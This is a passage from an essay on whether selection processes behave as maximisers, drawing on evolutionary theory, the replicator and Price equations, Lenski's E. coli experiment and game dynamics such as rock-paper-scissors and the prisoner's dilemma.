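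Natural selection has built many controllers into living things. In 1992, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that organisms are better thought of as executing adaptations than as maximising *fitness*, which roughly means success in leaving descendants. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their reason, which is that natural selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to each specific situation.

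Taste is the standard example. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky explains that a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest important foods fifty thousand years ago. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but the liking remains. Ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find. If taste buds were maximising fitness, cheeseburgers would start to disgust an overfed person and lettuce would become delicious. Yudkowsky compares them to a Phillips screwdriver, which its designer made for turning screws but which doesn't change shape to fit a flat-head screw.

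The contrast between executing instructions and maximising holds even though a chess program also only executes instructions. Some of the program's instructions compare moves by a score, whereas nothing in a taste bud compares meals by the number of grandchildren they will lead to. The slogan still allows organisms to have goals. For example, a person who compares six restaurants and picks the tastiest is maximising tastiness rather than fitness.

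*Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between selected and predictive behaviour, contrasts bacteria evolving antibiotic resistance with a hacker breaking into a secure system. The hacker is guided by predictions and can pursue the same aim on a different system, whereas behaviour shaped by selection tends to fail outside the conditions that shaped it. The essay also warns that people may wrongly assume a tradition or an organism can't be very refined because they see no thinking in it, when a long history of trial and error has refined it. Several readers found the boundary between the two kinds of behaviour fuzzy. One suggested that prediction is often internal selection among hypotheses, which is close to Demski's point about chess programs.

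### How to tell

Three tests are useful in practice, though each has exceptions.

**One test is to change the goal and see whether the behaviour follows.** If we tell the planner to sell as many loaves as she can without making a loss, she will work out that she should charge £1. The rule-follower can't use this instruction, so we would have to write her a new rule. But a thermostat passes too, since turning the dial gives it a new target. The test shows that a system has an adjustable target, which is close to what Flint calls retargetability, but not how the system reaches that target. A maximiser would fail the test if nobody could change its objective.

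**One test for a maximiser is whether it finds another route when its usual one is blocked.** In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, depending on what it senses. He doubts that a purely mechanical account would reveal what unites these behaviours. A thermostat has only one way to warm a room, so it fails if we cut the wire to the boiler. Water complicates the test, because a stream flows round a boulder. The best obstacle is therefore one that a system can get past only by moving away from its goal for a while. Water won't climb a ridge to reach a lower valley beyond it, and the local improver won't accept lower profits on the way from £3 to £1.60.

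**One test is whether the system compares options before it acts.** This test is the closest to the strict definition, but it requires access to the mechanism. A system can also fail it and still choose the best option. The planner may notice that the best price is always £2.50 plus half the cost of a loaf, and stop comparing prices. She will still charge the best price at any cost up to £5, but she is now following a rule she worked out earlier, much as an organism executes an adaptation. Nobody could tell this from how she responds to costs, only from how she responds to a change in the customers, such as the school's offer.

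### Whether the whole is the maximiser

These points concern individual participants, so a defender of premise 1 can still argue that the process as a whole is a maximiser. Suppose there are hundreds of villages, each with a baker who sets the price of a loaf by multiplying its cost by a fixed number and never reconsiders that number. Each baker also pays £44 a day in rent. When a loaf costs £1 to make, any multiplier between about 1.66 and 4.34 covers the rent, so prices vary widely. If the cost then doubles, only multipliers between about 1.64 and 1.86 do. The other bakers close, and newcomers copy someone who is still in business. Prices end up within about 22p of £3.50, the price the planner would have charged.

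No baker compared anything, but the trade as a whole responded to the new cost as a maximiser would. If behaviour under change is what matters, the defender can say that the trade was a maximiser all along and that we missed it by looking at individual bakers. This objection is serious because it uses one of the two standards that kept the word "maximiser" from being trivial.

Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) deals with the same issue in biology. As Robert Wilson's review of the book explains, Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists talk about agents. They may treat an evolved organism as if it had goals, for example when they say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. They may also treat natural selection itself as an agent that scrutinises variants and picks the best. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second usually leads to confusion.

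Okasha's condition for the justified kind is *unity of purpose*, meaning that an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. Some flowering plants don't meet this condition. They grow stamens, the organs that make pollen, but a gene in their mitochondria stops the pollen from forming. Mitochondria are parts of the cell that have their own genes and are inherited only through the female line, so pollen doesn't help those genes spread. Okasha says in the Big Biology interview that we can't say what such a plant is trying to do.

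He argues against treating selection as an agent because it has no foresight. He adds that the picture of selection climbing steadily towards the best variant comes from the simplest models, in which the environment stays the same and a variant's success doesn't depend on how common it is. Real populations seldom meet these conditions. According to Wilson, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness, despite well-known theorems in this area such as Fisher's.

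Some biologists don't accept that philosophers should settle this question. Andy Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that the idea of an agent is justified by the testable predictions it produces. A white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can be described as a fitness-maximising cell or as one part of the whole body's response to infection. Gardner accepts both descriptions because they lead to the same predictions. He adds that using either one doesn't require believing that a trait has reached its optimum. Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. We could equally say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria, much as a person puts up with a bad habit.

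Okasha's argument is a good answer to the claim that selection always acts like a maximiser. But it doesn't answer the example of the bakers, because I can see without a general theorem that the bakers as a whole did move to the best price. The defender needs only some cases like this.

 Their existence leads to a more radical defence of the objection, which comes from Dennett.

Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. If this works, and is the most efficient way to predict the thing, then the thing is an intentional system, as good chess computers are. According to *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett sees no further question about whether such a system "really" has goals. Dennett doesn't think this makes goals imaginary. In a passage quoted in *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict human beings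 particle by particle, and argues that they would still miss the objective patterns that appear only when one treats people as having beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that we should stop debating whether systems "are" agents. On this view, if the bakers' trade is easiest to predict as something that wants profit, it is as much a maximiser as anything is.

The pattern in the bakers' prices is real but limited. Suppose the cost of a loaf falls back to £1. A planner would return to £3 and make £80 a day. The surviving bakers all multiply the cost by between 1.66 and 1.86, so they now charge less than £2 and make between £44 and £54 a day. That pays the rent, so nobody closes and prices stay where they are. Someone who had taken the intentional stance towards the trade would have wrongly predicted £3. The trade had only ever removed bakers who couldn't pay the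 rent, which for a while gave the same result as maximising profit.

Dennett could accept all this, since his test is successful prediction. That test will often distinguish the planner from the trade without anyone looking inside them, if it covers a wide enough range of changes. Some other process might pass every such test without comparing anything. It would be an as-if maximiser, and calling it simply a maximiser would hide the fact that no part of it represents the outcome it reaches.

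We therefore have to say where we are looking before we can answer whether a maximiser is present. None of the bakers is a maximiser, and the system as a whole resembles one only under some conditions. Participants can also be maximisers when the whole is not. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that large technology companies routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, but that doesn't mean the market in which they compete compares anything. Premise 2 is about a participant, the character simulated inside a host. For the argument to remain valid, premise 1 must also be about participants, so a defender can't save premise 1 by pointing to the whole.

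## How selection narrows a population

The kind of selection that narrowed the bakers' prices also happens among organisms, and biologists can often work out how fast a population will narrow and how precise the result can be.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote the best-known list of conditions for evolution by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes two versions. Both require that individuals in a population differ and that some kinds leave more offspring than others. The 1970 version also requires fitness to be heritable, while the 1978 version requires offspring to resemble their parents in body and behaviour. The bakers fit the later version fairly well, with newcomers who copy them taking the place of offspring.

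Lewontin's conditions don't fit every case. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that if two kinds of bacteria leave two offspring each, but one does so in half the time, the faster kind soon takes over despite having no more offspring. A trait can also be useful and heritable without spreading. For example, tall plants might leave more seeds and have taller offspring on average, but the tall plants with the most seeds might be the ones whose offspring turn out short. Okasha therefore replaces two of Lewontin's conditions with the single condition that parents with more offspring must tend to have offspring with more of the trait.

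### Telling selection from design

A pigeon breeder's loft also meets Lewontin's conditions. The birds vary, chicks resemble their parents, and some birds leave more chicks because the breeder decides which ones mate. But a breeder who compares the birds and keeps those with the best tails is a maximiser, so a loft full of fantails is not evidence against premise 1. To distinguish natural selection from design, a recent proposal adds a fourth condition, "no teleology", which roughly means that nothing directs the process towards an end.

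Darwin made a similar distinction within farming and breeding. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance* explains that he contrasted "methodical" selection, in which people deliberately change a breed, with "unconscious" selection, which has no goal and happens even in environments people have made. For example, a farmer who sows part of each harvest favours plants that hold on to their grain, because grain that falls early isn't harvested. The farmer need not want such plants or even notice them. The ampicillin plate is similar because the experimenters chose the drug but didn't choose which bacteria survived.

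Purpose could also enter earlier, when the variants arise. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that mutations that protect *E. coli* from a virus can occur before the bacteria meet it. The virus affects which mutants spread but does not cause those mutations. Richard Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) describes this result as bringing bacteria into Darwin's theory. Not all variation is this random. Some bacteria copy pieces of an invading virus's DNA into their own, which protects them and their descendants from that virus. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* places such cases on a continuum from purely random changes to changes that closely fit a particular challenge.

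If "no teleology" ruled out every change that tends to be useful, it would exclude these bacteria, even though nothing in them represents a future without the virus. Lenski thinks such mechanisms presumably evolved by ordinary selection. The condition is more useful if it excludes only processes in which something represents a goal and chooses variants or parents to reach it. It then separates natural selection from the work of a maximiser, as premise 1 requires.

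### The replicator equation

Suppose a population of N organisms contains n of a certain type, and each of these leaves w offspring on average before it dies. The next generation will contain nw organisms of that type. If the average over the whole population is w̄ offspring each, the next generation will contain Nw̄ organisms altogether. The type's new share is therefore nw ÷ Nw̄. Since n ÷ N was its old share, p, we get

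p′ = p · w / w̄

This is the discrete *replicator equation*. p is the type's share in this generation, p′ is its share in the next, w is its *fitness*, and w̄ ("w-bar") is the mean fitness, which is the sum of each type's fitness multiplied by its share. A type's share grows if its fitness is above the mean. The mean rises as fitter types spread, so a type's share can grow at first and later shrink even if its own fitness stays the same.

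If we divide one type's equation by another's, w̄ cancels out, so each generation multiplies the ratio of their shares by the ratio of their fitnesses. This makes long calculations easy.

If a very large population starts with 1,024 equally common types, and one has a fitness of 1.1 while the others have a fitness of 1, the odds that a random member belongs to the favoured type are initially 1 to 1,023. These odds grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so after t generations they are 1.1ᵗ ÷ 1,023. The favoured type exceeds 99% of the population, or odds of 99 to 1, after 121 generations, when 1.1ᵗ first exceeds 99 × 1,023.

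We can also track our uncertainty about which type a random member belongs to. At first all 1,024 types are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 10 bits, which means it takes ten yes-or-no questions to identify the type.

| Generation | Share of the favoured type | Uncertainty about a random member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10 bits |
| 50 | 10% | 9.4 bits |
| 73 | 51% | 5.9 bits |
| 100 | 93% | 1.1 bits |
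| 121 | 99% | 0.2 bits |

After 50 generations the population had narrowed very little, although the favoured type's odds had grown at a steady rate from the start.

This is steering by the standard set earlier. Suppose a disaster in generation 60 kills nine-tenths of the favoured type and spares everything else. The type's odds fall to a tenth of what they were, but they recover in 25 generations and the type still takes over. It would do so from any starting mixture that contained it, so the basin of attraction is all such mixtures, and anybody who knew the fitnesses could predict the winner.

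The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. It only redistributes shares among types that already exist. It also treats the population as so large that luck doesn't matter, but in a real population luck can eliminate a good type while it is rare. The example also keeps fitness constant. If a type does worse as it becomes common, selection may preserve a mixture of types.

### What happens to the average

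Often we care about a trait, such as height, more than about types. In that case the tool to use is the equation of George Price, an American chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left side is the change in the average value of the trait, z, from parents to offspring. Cov(w, z) is the effect of selection. It is the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, w, which averages 1, and it is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The last term is the effect of transmission. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its own offspring, and E takes the average over parents, weighted by fitness.

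Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave 0.8 offspring each, while the other half are 20 cm tall and leave 1.2. The mean height is 15 cm. If offspring are exactly as tall as their parents, the next generation's mean is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 cm, so the covariance is 1 cm. If the soil is getting poorer and every plant ends up 1 cm shorter than its parent, the transmission term is −1 cm and the mean stays at 15 cm, although selection is as strong as before. Okasha, unlike Lewontin, would still call this natural selection.

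Price's equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that you win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replied that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation defines selection and does not predict its results. Both are right, but the equation therefore cannot be evidence against premise 1. It holds for a pigeon breeder's loft as well as for a plate of bacteria, and it describes an average, which can change while the population stays as varied as before.

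If the trait is fitness itself, and each type keeps the same fitness, we get a simple form of the *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. In the next generation each type has the share pw ÷ w̄, so the new mean fitness is the average of w² divided by w̄. The average of w² equals the variance of w plus w̄². Therefore

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

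Mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Among the 1,024 types, the variance is about 0.00001 at the start, because nearly every organism has the same fitness. It peaks at 0.0025 when the favoured type makes up half the population. At that point mean fitness rises by about 0.0024 per generation. In this simple case, selection then reduces the variance, and mean fitness stops rising once only one type is left.

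Mean fitness can fall as a population evolves, although people have often taken Fisher's theorem to mean that evolution always makes populations better. Baez (2021) shows in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that the change in mean fitness has two parts if a type's fitness depends on how many organisms of each type there are. The first part comes from shares shifting towards fitter types, and it equals the variance in fitness. (Baez treats time as continuous, so there is no division by the mean.) The second comes from changes in the fitnesses themselves, and it can be negative and larger in size than the first. Price and later writers, including Warren Ewens, argued that Fisher had meant only the first part. Ewens concluded that the theorem, read this way, lacks the biological substance Fisher had claimed for it.

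Baez proves that, with a suitable measure of distance between populations, the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which each type's share of the population is changing, taken over all types together. This holds even when fitnesses change. Differences in fitness therefore always change the makeup of the population, but they don't necessarily raise its average fitness.

Even where fitness is constant, the theorem covers only the types that are present, and the best of these may be far from the best possible. *The Price Equation Program* also divides the variance in fitness into an inherited part and a part due to the environment, and only the inherited part reaches the next generation. If some plants leave more seeds merely because they stand in better soil, their offspring do not inherit that advantage.

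### How fast selection can narrow

In a population of constant size, each organism leaves one surviving offspring on average. If none can leave more than two, a type's share can at most double each generation. A type that starts at one in 1,024 must double its share ten times to take over, so it needs at least ten generations.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura reached a limit of this kind in 1961. According to *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025), he held that when a type with starting share p takes over a population, selection adds log₂(1/p) bits of genetic information, which is 10 bits in our example. By this measure, a population that could double each generation gains at most one bit per generation. If the type's advantage is 10%, the rate is at most about 0.14 bits per generation.

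As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, J. B. S. Haldane had already found that the number of deaths selection needs to make a variant universal does not depend on the strength of selection. Stronger selection packs the deaths into fewer generations. For a variant that starts at one in 1,024, the total is nearly seven times the size of the population if selection is weak, because the natural logarithm of 1,024 is 6.9. Kimura pointed out that this total, as a multiple of population size, is the same quantity as the information gained. Dividing 6.9 by the natural logarithm of 2 converts it to 10 bits.

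*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* objects that information, in the modern sense, is about the relationship between two things, and that Kimura's formula can give strange results. For example, if there are only two types and the rarer one has a share of 1 in 1,024, we are already almost certain which type a random member belongs to before selection. Our uncertainty is about 0.01 bits, but the formula gives 10 bits if the rare type takes over. The objection is fair if we want to know how much uncertainty has disappeared. But if all types were equally fit, a type's chance of taking over by luck would equal its share, so Kimura's 10 bits measure how unlikely the outcome would have been without selection. His measure is close to Yudkowsky's with a default added.

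Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, build this comparison into their definition. They take the probability of each outcome with selection, ψ, and without it, φ, and calculate

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

where Σ means that we add up the results for all outcomes. Suppose 1,024 bacteria include a single mutant. By luck alone, its descendants would take over one time in 1,024. If selection made this certain, D would be 10 bits. With a 10% advantage, standard theory gives the mutant only about an 18% chance, since it usually dies out while it is still rare. D is then only about 1.1 bits. The measure is useful here because it is high when selection would produce similar results again and again, which is what distinguishes steering from concentration.

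Hledík and colleagues then prove a new limit on how much information can grow each generation. The limit is the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. In large populations this is much higher than the older limits, but selection comes near it only when selection is weak. Much of the effect of strong selection is to make a variant spread quickly, which doesn't count towards the final outcome. In the extreme case, only carriers of the variant reproduce, so it takes over in a single generation, and the population gains no more information for that amount of selection than the older limits allowed.

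Under the new limit, a species with an effective population of 10,000 could accumulate 600 million bits in a million generations, about a tenth of what the human genome could hold. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

The physicist David MacKay argued that a population which mixes its genes through sex can gain information faster than Kimura's limit. Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) rejects this and calls MacKay's assumption about how genes add up to fitness absurd. Hledík and colleagues agree with MacKay on at least the main point, that selection can exceed Kimura's limit.

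One simulation shows how selection can narrow a trait without settling any of the genes behind it. It has 40 organisms with 1,000 sites in their genomes, and each site can hold a good or a bad variant. Every good variant raises fitness by 1%. A random genome has about 500 good variants. With selection, mutation and mixing of genes, the population settles at roughly 670, so each site holds the good variant only about two times in three. Selection is hardly noticeable at any one site, where it accounts for just 0.088 bits. But random genomes would almost never reach the total of 670, for which the simulation gives 88 bits.

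### How precisely it can narrow

A narrowed population doesn't stay narrow by itself, because copying errors keep producing new variants. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that selection can maintain sequences only up to a certain length. *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics* (2026) describes this limit, his *error threshold*, as the greatest sequence length that organisms can reproduce faithfully, and hence the most information they can keep.

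Suppose one "master" sequence of L letters has a fitness of σ, and every other sequence has a fitness of 1. Each letter has a chance u of being copied wrongly, so a whole copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)ᴸ. We ignore the rare errors that turn another sequence back into the master. When the master is rare, its share is multiplied each generation by about σ(1 − u)ᴸ. It can persist only if this is more than 1, which means that

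L < ln σ / u, approximately.

If one letter in 1,000 is miscopied and the master sequence has a 10% advantage, selection can maintain a sequence of at most 95 letters. The replicator equation with copying errors included also gives the master sequence's final share of the population.

| Length of the sequence | Perfect copies | Final share of the master |
|---|---|---|
| 20 letters | 98% | 78% |
| 60 letters | 94% | 36% |
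| 100 letters | 90% | 0% |

At 100 letters, the master is still the fittest sequence and nine in ten of its copies are still perfect. But its 10% advantage no longer makes up for the 10% of copies lost to errors, so the population drifts apart into many different sequences. The maximum length rises only with the logarithm of the master's relative fitness. If the master were ten times as fit as its rivals, it could have about 2,300 letters. With a 10% advantage, cutting the error rate to a tenth would raise the limit from 95 letters to more than 950.

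Eigen's limit assumes that one sequence is best and all others are equally bad. Real genomes have many sites where a change does little harm, and Hledík and colleagues find that weak selection on such sites can maintain much more information than strong selection for the same loss of average fitness, especially in species that mix their genes. Even so, copying errors mean that more competition cannot make every outcome as exact as we like.

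### Lenski's twelve populations

In February 1988, Lenski began an experiment that shows how repeatable selection can be and where chance matters. He founded twelve populations of *E. coli*, six from each of two strains that differed only in a harmless genetic marker. Each population lives in a flask with a little glucose. Every day, somebody moves 1% of the culture into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over six to seven generations, before the glucose runs out. Nobody chooses which bacteria to move, so the experiment satisfies the "no teleology" condition, although people keep the surroundings constant.

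The team freezes a sample of every population at regular intervals. The bacteria survive freezing, so a population can later compete against its own ancestor. The marker makes one competitor form red colonies and the other white ones, and the researchers count the colonies before and after the contest. Fitness here is a ratio of growth rates, unlike the w of the replicator equation. A fitness of 1.7 means the evolved bacteria double 17 times while the ancestor doubles 10 times. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that different measures of fitness can rank mutants differently.

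After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, while two typical populations differed from each other by only a few per cent. This shows that selection steered them. The populations could not exchange genes and each depended on its own random mutations, so luck alone would not have raised them all to nearly the same level.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested nine bacterial populations between generations 40,000 and 60,000 and found that all nine were still gaining fitness. The measured gain was 5.1%, compared with 1.3% predicted by a curve that levels off at 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness and 3.9% predicted by a curve that keeps slowing down but has no ceiling. The bacteria were therefore changing in a predictable direction without settling at a known endpoint, which fits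 Yudkowsky's ordering of states better than Flint's fixed target set. Small differences between the populations also persisted.

How narrow the outcome looks again depends on which variable is measured. Lenski reports on the complete genomes of 264 bacteria from the twelve populations. In the populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 2% of the genes, but two populations hardly ever had the same mutation. Selection had made the populations very similar in fitness and fairly similar in which genes changed, while the exact changes to the DNA were largely a matter of chance.

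Bacteria with higher fitness in these contests can do worse by other measures. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the evolved populations produce fewer, though larger, cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. Selection had favoured bacteria that displaced their neighbours in a shared flask.

The flasks have always contained citrate as well as glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, some cells in one population began to feed on it. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that these citrate-eaters lived alongside the glucose-eaters for more than 10,000 generations before the glucose-eaters died out.

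None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to grow on citrate by generation 66,000. A shortage of mutations can't explain this, because each population had produced billions. Lenski explains that the change required an unusual rearrangement of DNA, which placed the gene for a transport protein next to a switch that turned it on. He adds that the bacteria could grow well on citrate only if they already carried certain other mutations, which had to be there for separate reasons. Blount, Borland and Lenski reported the discovery in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), and National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* quotes their conclusion that small accidents can send identical populations along different paths.

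This result shows the role of chance. Selection explains why citrate-eaters spread once they existed, but nobody could have predicted in 1988 which flask they would appear in, or whether they would appear at all. Thirty years into the experiment, it was still unclear why the change had taken so long and happened only once, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

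Some critics think the experiment exaggerates the role of chance. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that if Lenski had started with a different strain of *E. coli*, all twelve populations would probably have evolved to use citrate quickly. If so, the change was rare because of the ancestor he happened to pick. Relying on one ancestor also limits the evidence for steering. Because the twelve populations began almost identical, they can show that fitness rises despite different chance events, but not how wide the basin is. Testing that would require starting with many different strains.

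## When competition does not narrow or does not improve anything

Lenski's twelve populations all became fitter as they competed for sugar, but competition does not always improve a population or narrow it to one type. It can make a population cycle through the same types, keep several types alive together, or leave every member worse off. Luck alone can eliminate every type but one, even if none was better than the others.

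### Going round in circles

Suppose a very large population contains three types, called rock, paper and scissors, whose members meet at random. The winner of each contest gains a point, the loser loses one, and a tie is worth nothing. If each type grows in proportion to its average score, as in the replicator equation, and r, p and s are the three shares, then

- rock grows at the rate s − p, because it beats scissors and loses to paper;
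- paper grows at the rate r − s;
- scissors grows at the rate p − r.

The three rates add up to zero, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so r × p × s never changes. *The Replicator Dynamics of Zero-Sum Games Arise from a Novel Poisson Algebra* (Griffin, 2021) shows that the same holds in any zero-sum game of this kind if every row of the payoff table adds up to zero.

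If a population starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, the product of the three shares is 1/32 and stays there. The product would be 1/27 if the shares were equal and 0 if any type died out, so neither can happen. While rock is common, paper spreads, which lets scissors spread, and then rock again. Each share swings between about 19% and 50% for ever. From a start of 80% rock and 10% each of the others, the shares swing between about 3% and 80%. The starting shares determine which loop the population follows, and a disturbance just moves it to a different one.

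The averages are predictable, however. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (2026) cites the well-known result that the average over a full cycle is an equilibrium, which here means a third of each type. The process therefore appears to steer if one records only long-run averages, but not if one records the current shares.

With more than three types, some may die out while the shares of the rest keep changing. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that in zero-sum games of this kind, any type that appears in no equilibrium dies out. If we add to rock-paper-scissors a "pebble" that ties with scissors but loses to rock and paper, the pebble disappears and the other three keep cycling.

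Perfect loops require wins and losses to balance exactly, according to a theorem in *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014). If a win helps a type more than a loss hurts it, the population spirals in towards equal shares. If a win helps less, the population spirals out, and each type in turn comes closer to extinction. When wins and losses balance, the population still spirals out if it reproduces in separate generations. Each generation then multiplies the three shares by three numbers that average 1. The product of such numbers is less than 1 unless they are all equal, so the product of the shares, r × p × s, shrinks. But no type takes over and stays in the lead in any of these versions, provided that the population is large enough for luck not to matter.

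The types in this model never change their behaviour, whereas *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two players who learn. Each player gradually makes a move more often if it has done better than her average, and less often if it has done worse. When a tie was worth nothing to either player, their habits changed in a regular way. When one player gained 0.25 points from a tie at the other's expense, three of the five starting points with reported figures led to chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. At 0.5 points, four did. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that nobody can predict which kind an arbitrary one will be.

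The players never approached the equilibrium, which is to make each move a third of the time. On average they earned exactly what they would have earned there, so learning gained them nothing. Sato and colleagues point out that a player could do better by extrapolating her opponent's behaviour if it were regular, but that extrapolating is very hard when the behaviour is chaotic.

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, generated two-player games at random. They looked for loops, in which players who keep making the best reply to each other's last move return to where they began. When each player had ten moves to choose from and the two players' payoffs were strongly opposed (a correlation of −0.7), 97.3% of games had at least one loop. The loops also predicted well how often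 six learning rules would fail to settle. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that in complicated random games, the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

Real contests are not random, as Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge. They compare their work with that of the ecologist Robert May, who showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, although many real ones have lasted a long time. Boone and Piliouras also note that the replicator equation leads to an equilibrium when the players' interests are closely aligned. So we can't use these results to estimate how many real markets or ecosystems fail to settle, but we do need a reason to expect a complicated, competitive one to settle.

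### Several types side by side

Some strains of *E. coli* compete as in rock-paper-scissors. One strain makes a toxin called colicin, a second is sensitive to it, and a third is resistant. *Spatial structure*, a review of research on microbial communities, explains that the producers kill the sensitive bacteria, the sensitive bacteria outgrow the resistant ones because resistance slows growth, and the resistant bacteria outgrow the producers because making the toxin slows growth even more.

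In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested whether all three could survive together. They kept the strains in three environments, with three replicates of each:

- In the flask, the bacteria grew in shaken liquid, and the researchers moved a small sample into fresh liquid every day.
- On the static plate, the bacteria grew on a surface. Every day the researchers pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, so each patch of bacteria kept its place.
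- The mixed plate was the same, except that they pressed it onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the patches.

The researchers counted each strain every 24 hours, or about ten bacterial generations, for a week. On the static plates, all three strains remained abundant. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, the sensitive strain and the producers fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain. The mixed plates show that the difference came from the mixing, not from growing in liquid.

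Photographs of the static plates showed resistant patches advancing on producers, and producers advancing on sensitive bacteria. Each strain made only local gains, which another strain soon reversed. In a grid simulation by Kerr and colleagues, mixing spread the producers everywhere, and they quickly killed off the sensitive strain. With no sensitive bacteria left to outgrow them, the resistant bacteria then displaced the producers. The resistant strain still won when the researchers changed the starting proportions and arrangement, so mixing did steer the contest toward one outcome. The same three competitors therefore produced a narrow, predictable outcome when they were mixed and lasting variety when they were not.

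The researchers stopped the experiment after only a week because the sensitive strain was producing new resistant mutants. Living on a surface also doesn't always keep all three strains alive. *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions* describes a similar trio that started as a single mixed droplet and spread outwards. The sensitive strain died out, and the other two divided the edge of the colony between them.

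Becoming a better fighter may not help in such a contest. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, let the three types defeat their victims at different speeds. At the balance point, each type's share is proportional to the speed of the contest between the other two. If rock began to crush scissors twice as fast, rock's share at that point would fall from a third to a quarter, and the share of paper, which beats rock, would rise to a half. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains* describes a laboratory version in which three engineered strains of *E. coli* each made a different toxin, and the weakest strain came to dominate.

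Types can also coexist without chasing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes the Hawk-Dove game, in which hawks fight over food and doves retreat from hawks. Suppose the food is worth 2 and an injury costs 4. A hawk takes all the food from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight until one is injured, so each hawk loses 1 on average. Hawks do better than doves when they make up less than half the population, and worse when they make up more than half, so any mixture of the two settles at half and half. Competition therefore drives the population to a precise mixture, but the average payoff there is 0.5, half of what doves would get without hawks.

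### Narrowing that leaves everyone worse off

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose organisms inherit one of these two behaviours, meet at random, and leave offspring in proportion to their points. If the share of cooperators is p, then

average for a cooperator = 3p

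average for a defector = 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

When a share p of the population cooperates, defectors earn 1 + p more than cooperators. This lead is always positive, so defectors always spread. But the population's average payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which falls as cooperators become rarer.

| Generation | Share of defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.87 |
| 9 | 58% | 2.08 |
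| 11 | 89% | 1.33 |
| 13 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

This is strong steering, because a single line of defectors that breeds true will take over almost the whole population, however large it is. In Baez's terms, the population shifts towards the fitter type in every generation, but the fitness of both types falls by more than this shift adds to the average. No organism compares options, and the group isn't maximising its average payoff, which falls from the highest that any mixture of the two types can have to the lowest.

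Viruses have done this in the laboratory. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press' *Experimental Demonstration of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an experiment that Paul Turner and Lin Chao published in 1999. Their virus, φ6, infects bacteria and uses their cells to copy itself. The ancestral viruses had usually infected each cell alone. Turner and Chao grew them for 250 generations at a higher density, with about five viruses in each cell, and obtained a strain that competed better inside a shared cell.

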